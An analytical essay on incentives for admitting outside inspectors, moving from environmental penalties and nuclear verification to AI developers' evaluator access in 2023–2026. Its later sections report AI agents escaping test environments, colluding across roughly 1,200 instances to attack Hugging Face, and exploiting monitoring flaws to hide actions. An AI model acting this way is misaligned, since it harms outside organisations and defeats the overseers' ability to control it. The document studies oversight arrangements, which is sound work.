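Companies that break environmental laws lose market value, but Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, leaving little or no loss to attribute to reputation. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the researchers collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and had penalty data for 148. First reports of an allegation lowered share values by 1.69% on average. When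 the researchers excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation made up about a fifth of the loss, but they could not distinguish that fifth from zero.

Mirova points out that the data end before social media and the growth of sustainable investing, which might have made investors less forgiving. So far, these changes don't seem to have had that effect. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original result and repeated the analysis with newer cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases than in the original ones, and the reputational part of the loss was again insignificant.

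The usual explanation is that fraud harms people who trade with the company, while pollution mostly harms people who don't. A bank that catches a borrower lying will charge more for the next loan. A family downstream of a factory may never have bought anything from it, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. The factory's customers may dislike the pollution, but they still get the product they paid for.

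Fraud might instead damage a company's reputation more than a chemical spill does because it reveals dishonest managers, whereas a spill may reveal only a faulty valve. Armour and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. They compared different kinds of misconduct under the same British regulators and found that companies that had harmed customers or investors suffered large reputational losses. Share prices did not react when the victims were third parties, even though the misconduct, such as letting criminals launder money, also reflects badly on management. But a study this size could miss a small reaction.

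This is a problem for dangerous technologies, because an explosion, an epidemic or an AI-assisted attack may mostly harm people who never dealt with the company. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a company gains 20 from a clean finding, loses 100 from a bad one, and loses 7 to leaks and hosting either way, with no reward for agreeing to the evaluation or penalty for refusing. If it is 95% sure of a clean finding, it expects 19 − 5 − 7 = +7, so it lets the evaluators in. But if they are looking for a danger to strangers, and the company's customers and investors care only a tenth as much, it expects 1.9 − 0.5 − 7 = −5.6 and refuses, although it is just as confident of passing.

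A company unsure what evaluators will find is easier to persuade to admit them when the possible danger is to strangers rather than customers. If it sees an even chance of a bad finding, it expects to lose 47 by admitting evaluators who look for a danger to customers, but only 11 if they look for a danger to strangers. In the second case, a fairly small penalty for refusing would be enough to persuade it.

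In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues argue that regulators should impose much greater penalties for harm to third parties, since the market imposes so little. Larger penalties should make companies more careful, but they also raise b, which gives a doubtful company more reason to keep evaluators out. A government that raises fines for the danger itself would also need to raise the penalty for refusing inspection, or promise leniency to companies that let evaluators find the problem. Trout similarly argues that markets help discipline companies over small risks and product faults, but do too little about catastrophes that harm third parties.

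Industrial accidents are a partial exception. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2009) examined 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their value over two days, and each casualty corresponded to a further loss of $164 million. *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility* estimates the loss at between $465 million and $720 million per death.

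These sums are far larger than a court would normally award for one death. But explosions that kill people also tend to destroy more equipment and close plants for longer, so the sums don't isolate the effect of reputation. The victims are also often employees, a group the company has to keep dealing with. In the study of volatility, which measures how sharply prices swing, the effects were also brief, lasting almost four weeks after an accident caused by failed equipment and about two weeks after a safety violation.

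### Sharing a reputation with rivals

An accident at one company can lower the value of its competitors. Outsiders can't easily see which plants are safe, so they may judge them all by the one that had an accident. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King cite earlier research finding that a drug recall reduced the combined value of 50 rival drug companies by 1%, and that General Motors lost more when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars than the recalling company did.

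Barnett and King measured this effect in the American chemical industry from 1980 to 2000. They collected 92 accidents that had injured or killed someone, excluding the Bhopal disaster, and followed the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each accident. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of the industry's Responsible Care programme, it cost them about 1.1%. After the programme began, the loss was negligible.

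If eleven companies were each worth $1 billion in the years after Bhopal, an accident at one of them would cost the other ten about $11 million each, or $110 million in all. The company that had the accident would lose only about $10 million, based on the loss of about 1% over the whole period. It would therefore have far too little reason to spend money on safety, and the other ten would have good reason to want someone to check on it.

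The same concern led American nuclear operators to inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Chemical companies instead organised thousands of plant tours, spent millions on advertising, and let members assess themselves for more than a decade. Even so, King reports in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public concern. A shared reputation gives an industry a reason to reassure the public, but it leads to outside inspection only if the public won't accept anything less.

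A shared reputation also tempts companies to free-ride. Barnett and King found that investors reacted less to accidents at member companies once Responsible Care existed, which benefited the whole industry. When another company had an accident, members were no better protected than non-members. A company could therefore stay out, pay nothing and still benefit from its rivals' efforts. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists free-riding, the tendency to attract poor performers, and moral hazard, in which members relax once they have the group's good name.

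Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal, rather than the programme, had calmed investors after 1989, and found no clear effect of the time that had passed. They also found that the reaction softened mainly for accidents at member companies, which fading memories would be unlikely to explain. But the programme coincided with many other changes, and accidents explain only 1% to 2% of the movement in these share prices.

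Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the reputation of the whole AI industry, and sees the same collective problem in preventing it. Because there are few leading AI developers, each would bear a larger share of the common loss than a typical chemical company does, and they could more easily agree on joint inspections. But an accident might also send customers to a rival, and a developer that expected to gain them would be less eager to help prevent it.

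Governments can also suffer for one another's conduct. Iraq's secret nuclear programme drove policymakers to strengthen inspections, as Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), and honest states faced the stricter checks too.

### Sovereignty, status and useful doubt

A state may object to inspection even when it has nothing to hide. Baker lists respect for sovereignty, a state's right to govern its own territory without outside interference, among the pressures on those who negotiate inspections. The most intrusive inspections have often followed a defeat, as in Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991, so accepting inspectors can look like submission. Leaders can win support at home by turning inspectors away, while a company's managers would find it much harder to win customers by defying a safety inspector.

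States also care about status. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the country's 1998 nuclear tests in his article *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He objected to a system in which five powers could keep nuclear weapons and everyone else had to do without. Inspection offends less when both sides submit to it, and concerns about sovereignty and status don't always prevent a deal. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where they based their nuclear weapons, as Baker points out.

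States can also benefit from looking dangerous. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström model a small state that may or may not have built weapons of mass destruction. It can refuse inspections to keep a more powerful state unsure. If the doubt deters an attack, the small state has less reason to pay for real weapons, so ambiguity can reduce their spread. The powerful state is worse off in one respect, because it has to decide what to do without knowing whether the weapons exist.

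As an invented example, suppose a hostile neighbour would gain 30 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 100 by attacking an armed one. It attacks only if it puts the chance of weapons below 23%. An unarmed state that lets inspectors confirm it has no weapons is then in more danger than one that refuses them. In the decision rule, g is negative because a clean finding harms the state.

Before 2003, Iraq had to worry about Iran, which might attack if it thought Iraq was weak, and the United States, which might attack if it thought Iraq was armed. Suppose the United States would gain 40 by removing real weapons and lose 60 by invading when there were none. It would then attack if it thought the probability of weapons was above 60%. Suppose also that Iran would attack if it thought the probability was below 23%. If both countries draw the same conclusions from what they see, Iraq is safe only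 while their estimate stays between 23% and 60%. This is difficult because Iran would also see any inspectors' reports that Iraq showed the United States.

Some evidence suggests that Saddam took this risk knowingly. After his capture he told an FBI interviewer, George Piro, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond if he kept inspectors out. His cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid told American interrogators that Saddam had privately admitted having no such weapons. Al-Majid said Saddam still rejected a suggestion that Iraq remove all doubt, because doing so might encourage Israel to attack.

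Both men were prisoners explaining a disaster after it had happened, and Iraq's public behaviour doesn't look much like a bluff, since it kept denying that it had any weapons. It readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages the following month. In her research on the regime, Braut-Hegghammer puts more weight on the trap that Iraq's earlier lies had created, and on officials who failed to do or report what their leaders wanted. Fear of Iran and Israel may explain why Saddam sometimes wasn't fully open, but it can't explain why Iraq destroyed its weapons and then tried so hard to persuade people that it had.

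Ambiguity has worked better for Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. But most outside experts believe it has them, and because Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty doesn't require it to open all its nuclear sites. The United States, its most powerful ally, doesn't press it to do so either.

### Can danger advertise an AI model?

An AI developer doesn't need to deter an invasion, but it might still benefit when evaluators find that its model is dangerous, because many dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that can break into well-defended computers can probably help a security company find weaknesses in its own systems, and a military customer may want the dangerous ability itself. The finding would then make the model more attractive to these buyers, even though it shows a risk to other people.

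Suppose that publishing such a result earns a developer 15 in extra sales and costs it 10 through stricter regulation, so that the "bad" finding is worth a net 5. If a clean finding is worth 20, leaks and hosting cost 7, and nothing else is at stake, the developer admits evaluators if it sees at least a 13% chance of a clean result. If a bad finding instead cost it a net 100, it would need to be at least 89% sure of a clean result.

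Nobody seems to have measured whether findings of danger bring in customers. The best-known anecdote is from February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode attracted attention, but OpenAI had no commercial language model to sell at the time, so the episode doesn't show that fear increases sales. It is also weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, since a sincere warning and a publicity stunt would both have made headlines.

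Share prices are less useful here than they were for chemical accidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when they began to publish findings about dangerous abilities. A researcher with access to their sales records could compare new orders before and after each report. The comparison would have to account for the better models that developers usually release with these reports, since those would attract customers anyway.

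The effect should also depend on what the evaluators find. A bank might be impressed by a model that can discover flaws in software, but it would be alarmed by one that ignores instructions or deletes files without permission, because the bank would be the victim. If danger does help sell AI, developers should be more willing to let evaluators measure what a model can do than test whether anyone can control it.

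## What AI developers have granted, and when

The first outside tests of advanced AI models measured what the models could do and barely examined how developers controlled them. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic let METR, a Californian nonprofit then called ARC Evals, test GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release. METR checked whether the models could copy themselves to other computers and gather resources without human help, and concluded that they couldn't yet.

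Developers granted little access after those tests. In 2024 critics complained that METR seemed to have had no special access since then, although many people working on AI safety assumed that it had. Google DeepMind had done slightly more, giving Britain's government institute minimal access to a model and paying outside groups to test Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks. Those groups could switch off the safety filters but otherwise saw only the model's answers.

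The companies may have had practical reasons for the gap, so it doesn't show that they had something to hide. Anthropic had complained that working with METR took a lot of scientific and engineering support. Someone familiar with the work later blamed ordinary disorder, since Anthropic was rebuilding the software that ran its models and both organisations kept changing their contacts. An employee of one developer reportedly thought outside evaluators were slow, and worse than the developer's own staff at drawing out a model's abilities. If these accounts are right, hosting evaluators took a lot of work (c in the decision rule) and developers gained little expertise from it (part of M). Refusing also had almost no consequences (r), because few people noticed.

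Governments then became regular testers. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI offered the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next major model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, the offer came after Jan Leike, a former safety researcher, claimed that OpenAI had broken a promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute that August. The British and American institutes later tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings.

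By November 2025, most leading developers reported some outside testing. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, compared eight of them. The 2025 entries below come mainly from its comparison.

| Date, developer and model | Evaluator | Depth and length of access | Who paid | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 | METR | Models before release; length unclear | METR | Terms not public |
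| 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unnamed groups | Black-box, filters on or off; some weeks | Google | Terms not public |
| 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | British and US institutes | Models before release; length unclear | The two governments | Institutes published reports; terms not public |
| 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | British institute, Apollo Research | Early versions; about a week | Not disclosed | Evaluators, after Anthropic's review |
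| 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, SecureBio and both institutes | Version without safety training or filters; two to three weeks at most | OpenAI offered payment; some declined | OpenAI had to approve work on unreleased models |
| 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed groups | Black-box, filters off; three to five weeks at most | Google | Google's staff wrote the reports |
| 2025, xAI's Grok 4 | Unnamed | Version without safety training or filters; over five weeks at most | Not disclosed | Evaluators, after xAI's review |
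| 2025, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 | Chinese state academy (CAICT) | Version without safety training or filters; no limit on queries | Not disclosed | Evaluators, once the model was out |
| 2025, Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | None mentioned | – | – |

Several of these entries are based on the companies' own survey answers, so "None mentioned" may mean either that nobody outside the company tested the model or that the company didn't disclose the testing. Z.ai's terms look the most generous, but the evaluator belongs to a Chinese ministry and the description comes from Z.ai itself.

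Outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5 after OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely. The results could inform the decision to release it publicly, but they came too late to prevent harm from its use inside OpenAI.

### The incidents and pledges of 2026

In March 2026, before the scandals of that summer, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic didn't know about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer.

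In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate. The three investigators had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In August they reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

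The investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine data from the affected infrastructure. They also had far more records than three people could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work they described as often wrong or overconfident. Their report is good evidence that the agents under investigation cooperated, but weaker evidence about what else the records contain.

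METR and Redwood were also running a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system, from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that agents could have used one of the flaws the evaluators found to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes. OpenAI says it realised only the day before the review began that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. Such a review takes more than a day to arrange, so OpenAI had probably planned it before then.

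Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and had got into other organisations' real systems. By October, METR was investigating those cases as well, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators employee-like access whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed support but made no similar commitment.

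Six days later Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but wants pooled or government money to replace this in the long run.

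Accenture already did a lot of business with Anthropic. The two had agreed to train 30,000 people on Claude so that Accenture could sell it to clients, and Accenture expected its work with AI partners to more than double in a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR's independence is also disputed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, points to its ties with Anthropic's staff and investors, while METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

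On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It requires much less than Altman's pledge, because a company can hire an auditor without giving them the access an employee has.

### Who has started work, and on what terms

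The first embedded evaluators under the September pledges had started work by 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

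Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to redact information in a few categories agreed beforehand, but METR may tell readers whether it thinks the redactions were justified. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

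METR has already published two reports on Anthropic, on 5 November, under an earlier arrangement. Anthropic could then remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It is too soon to know how much METR will be able to publish under the narrower redaction categories agreed in October.

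OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access, but it can ask for more during the pilot and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A team from Apollo Research will stay for four months under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access".

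| Date and developer (2026) | Evaluator | Depth and length of access | Who paid | Who controlled publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, Anthropic | METR | One person; part of the agent monitoring; three weeks | METR | Full terms unclear | Charnock and colleagues |
| July–August, OpenAI | METR, Redwood | Three people; records of the Hugging Face attack; six days | METR took no payment; Redwood's funding unclear | Full terms unclear | Mother Jones |
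| July–August, OpenAI | METR, Redwood | Two people; code, documents and some staff; three weeks | METR took no payment; Redwood's funding unclear | Summary only; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't disclose it | The Straits Times |
| August–October, Anthropic | METR | Internal data and staff interviews; about 11 weeks | METR | METR, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public | METR |
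| From September, Anthropic | Accenture | Employee-like access planned | Anthropic | No settled standard | Anthropic |
| From October, Anthropic | METR | Six people; employee-like access; no end date announced | METR | METR, with narrow redactions | CNA |
| From November, OpenAI | Apollo | Six people; selected models, data and staff; four months | Not disclosed | Apollo, but OpenAI can redact confidential information | Mowshowitz |
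| From November, OpenAI | METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; length unclear | METR | Full terms unclear | Mowshowitz |
| From November, OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internals; length unclear | Not disclosed | Goodfire will publish some findings; the main audience is OpenAI | Mowshowitz |
| From December, OpenAI | Transluce | A few models and selected tests; six weeks | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Transluce, but OpenAI can redact, and results on internal-only models stay private | Transluce |

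METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it free use of their models, which it also needs for its other research. A developer could make METR's work harder by withdrawing that access.

### What the law requires and rewards

The EU's Code of Practice contains the most detailed rules. A developer that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators assess its models for systemic risk, unless it has shown that a model is as safe as one already assessed, or can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. The code's examples of adequate access include access to a model's activations and gradients, and to versions of it with the fewest safety measures. None of the entries in the Future of Life Institute's comparison mentions activations or gradients. The European Commission couldn't fine developers under the law behind the code until August 2026, so signatories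 had lost little by falling short.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of these companies. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on safety frameworks, as Charnock and colleagues quote it. Each developer writes its own framework, so an auditor could confirm that a developer did what it had promised without finding out whether the promises were good enough. The law requires developers to show auditors their records, but it doesn't clearly give auditors wider access to the company.

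Neither of California's two laws requires developers to undergo an assessment. According to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 813 lets evaluators seek a state designation, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. SB 813 offers developers only the small legal benefit described earlier, that a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence in a lawsuit. AB 1405 puts duties on auditors and doesn't reward developers for hiring them. These laws can't explain much of what developers granted in 2026, because California has yet to designate any evaluators.

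### Too few companies for statistics

The 2025 comparison covered eight developers, too few for a regression. Four of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had signed at least the safety chapter of the EU code, and all four reported outside tests. Only one of the other four did. If signing had nothing to do with testing, a pattern this strong would still turn up about 7% of the time. The four signatories were also the only American developers in the comparison whose models outsiders couldn't download, so no statistical method could separate the effects of signing the code, being American and keeping the model closed.

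Anyone can download Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1 and study its internals without asking permission, so the apparent refusals by Meta and DeepSeek did not stop outsiders from examining these models. Downloading gives deeper access to the model than any evaluator in the first table received, but only after release, and it doesn't show how Meta or DeepSeek uses models internally. Alibaba's apparent refusal is different because outsiders could use Qwen3-Max only through Alibaba.

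We can still compare the timing and terms of each grant with what each motive would lead us to expect.

### Rewards, expertise and the threat of law

Developers went from offering outside evaluators a week of questions and answers to giving six people office space, at a time when contracts, insurance and legal protection were hardly available as rewards for access. Such rewards therefore can't have been the main reason access deepened.

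The need for expertise explains some of the access that AI developers have granted. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), OpenAI told the US government that no single organisation could easily hire world-class experts on every risk, and that it had worked with outside biosecurity specialists. In 2025 OpenAI reported that outside reviewers had changed how it estimated the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, its downloadable model. It asked them to review the method rather than repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the leading developers had the necessary computers and skills. The need for expertise therefore gives a developer good reason to seek specialist advice, but less reason to hand a general evaluation to outsiders.

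A developer that wants only expertise doesn't need a public report. It would want a full account for itself and might show outsiders a little of it. The review of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August fits this pattern, since OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. The agreement with Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, fits it too. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. But a desire for expertise alone can't explain why Anthropic gave METR the right to publish findings that Anthropic doesn't like.

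Some of the dates coincide with the threat of regulation. In August 2024, when OpenAI signed its agreement with the US institute, California's legislature was passing SB 1047, which would have made large developers hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed the bill, which the governor vetoed in September, and argued for federal rules instead. Agreeing to a voluntary federal test was useful to a company making that argument. Anthropic signed the same kind of agreement, even though it had said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Resistance to regulation is therefore a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision, though it may explain OpenAI's.

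The 2026 accord gives the same mixed evidence. OpenAI linked its November agreements to the accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* takes this as an admission that political pressure forced it to sign. California sued OpenAI in the same week, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control. The lawsuit can't have caused the agreements, since companies don't negotiate four contracts in a few days and Transluce dated its announcement 13 November. Fear of a lawsuit might have contributed, but a company under less pressure could have signed the same contracts because it saw value in them.

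Money may also have mattered. METR's November reports appeared just before Anthropic's planned stock market flotation, which could be the largest ever. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI was the main reason. Investors might welcome that finding, even though it alarms people who worry about losing control of AI.

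However, the timing is weak evidence for that motive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the company started this work with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate. The reports also contained awkward news for a company about to sell shares. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

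### Access after a scandal

If concern for reputation drives access, developers should grant it after something has damaged their reputation, and they often did. OpenAI's offer to the US institute followed Leike's accusation, its investigators arrived after the Hugging Face attack, and the September pledges followed a summer of incidents and a public resignation.

The decision rule suggests why a scandal can make a company more willing to be evaluated: it has less reputation left to lose and more to regain. In the earlier example, a host's reputation was worth 120 if outsiders were certain its technology was sound. When they put the chance at five in six, a clean finding added 20 and a bad one subtracted 100. Leaks and hosting took another 7, so the host had to be 89% sure of passing before it would agree. If an incident cuts outsiders' confidence to a half, a clean finding adds 60 and a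 bad one subtracts 60, so the host needs to be only 56% sure.

OpenAI gave outside evaluators less access than Anthropic did and took longer to do so, although by that reasoning its worse summer should have led it to give more. METR was inside Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's pledge, on terms close to what he had promised. OpenAI took 65 days to announce its agreements, which fell short of what Altman had pledged. OpenAI admitted that METR's alignment assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI approves the members of some teams and chooses which staff some evaluators can question.

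An incident also changes what the company believes about itself. OpenAI may have become less sure that an assessment would find no problems, and so have wanted a narrower one. Or it may have had more secrets at risk, or been less prepared, since Anthropic had first let METR inside in March, months before OpenAI did. Outsiders can't tell from the contract terms which explanation is right.

Developers who sincerely feared what their models might do would have acted in much the same sequence as developers worried about their reputations. The Hugging Face attack embarrassed OpenAI and also taught it something about its models. Anthropic's pilot in March is the best evidence that fear or curiosity was a separate motive, because it came before the summer's scandals. But Anthropic attracts staff and customers partly through its reputation for safety, so it has more to gain from an early pilot than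 most of its rivals do.

Making the pledges was easy compared with what followed. Altman matched Amodei's promise very quickly, as we would expect if a leading developer looks bad for staying silent once another has spoken. He got the credit before anyone had seen the terms. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's November announcement mentioned its commitments under the accord but not Altman's pledge, and worries that the company is retreating to those weaker commitments. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, which would be some evidence against that. Google, Meta and xAI have signed the same accord, but none of them seems to have announced an embedded evaluator, so if they were imitating respectable peers, they don't seem to have gone as far as granting access yet.

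Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. This explanation is plausible, and METR's freedom to publish supports it. The arrangement also serves Anthropic's interests, because by funding and hosting the first embedded evaluators, Anthropic will help set the standards others use to judge it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Kalkar and colleagues fear that if developers routinely set the terms of evaluation, it will come to serve them more than the public.

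### Secrets and bad news

A company protecting trade secrets can be expected to restrict information that would help rivals but allow the disclosure of bad news, while a company hiding bad news can be expected to restrict anything embarrassing. These motives are hard to tell apart when the same document would both help rivals and embarrass the company.

Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence about the speed of its research from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. The unwelcome conclusions stayed in. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's record so far suggests that it doesn't use redactions mainly to protect its image.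 If it did, it would have wanted METR's statement about the threshold removed. But it may not have had the right to remove it, and readers can't check METR's conclusions without the missing evidence.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details were commercially sensitive and would have given others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. Both reasons may be sincere, but either would lead to the same redactions, so the redactions don't show which mattered more. Anthropic could distinguish between the two by letting a government institute read the missing evidence in confidence. The institute could then check METR's reasoning without helping a competitor.

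Anthropic's exclusion of legally privileged information needs watching because it may cover some of the documents an evaluator would most want to read after an incident. Lawyers have good reason to keep their advice confidential, but they also become involved when something has gone badly wrong.

OpenAI's limits are more closely related to its recent trouble. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, even though internal models carried out the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see them even if the public doesn't. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI can't demand that Apollo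 redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

These restrictions also have an innocent explanation. Rivals could use results about an unreleased model to learn what OpenAI is about to sell, and an employee speaking casually may get things wrong. Developers also fear that evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor, according to a Reuters report cited by The Straits Times. In the July pilot, OpenAI had the evaluators accompanied on site and kept their computers on the premises. Those precautions address theft directly, whereas a ban on publishing results about internal models protects both secrets and reputation. If Transluce's report shows that OpenAI readily approved requests for embarrassing material and refused only technical details, the innocent explanation will look much stronger.
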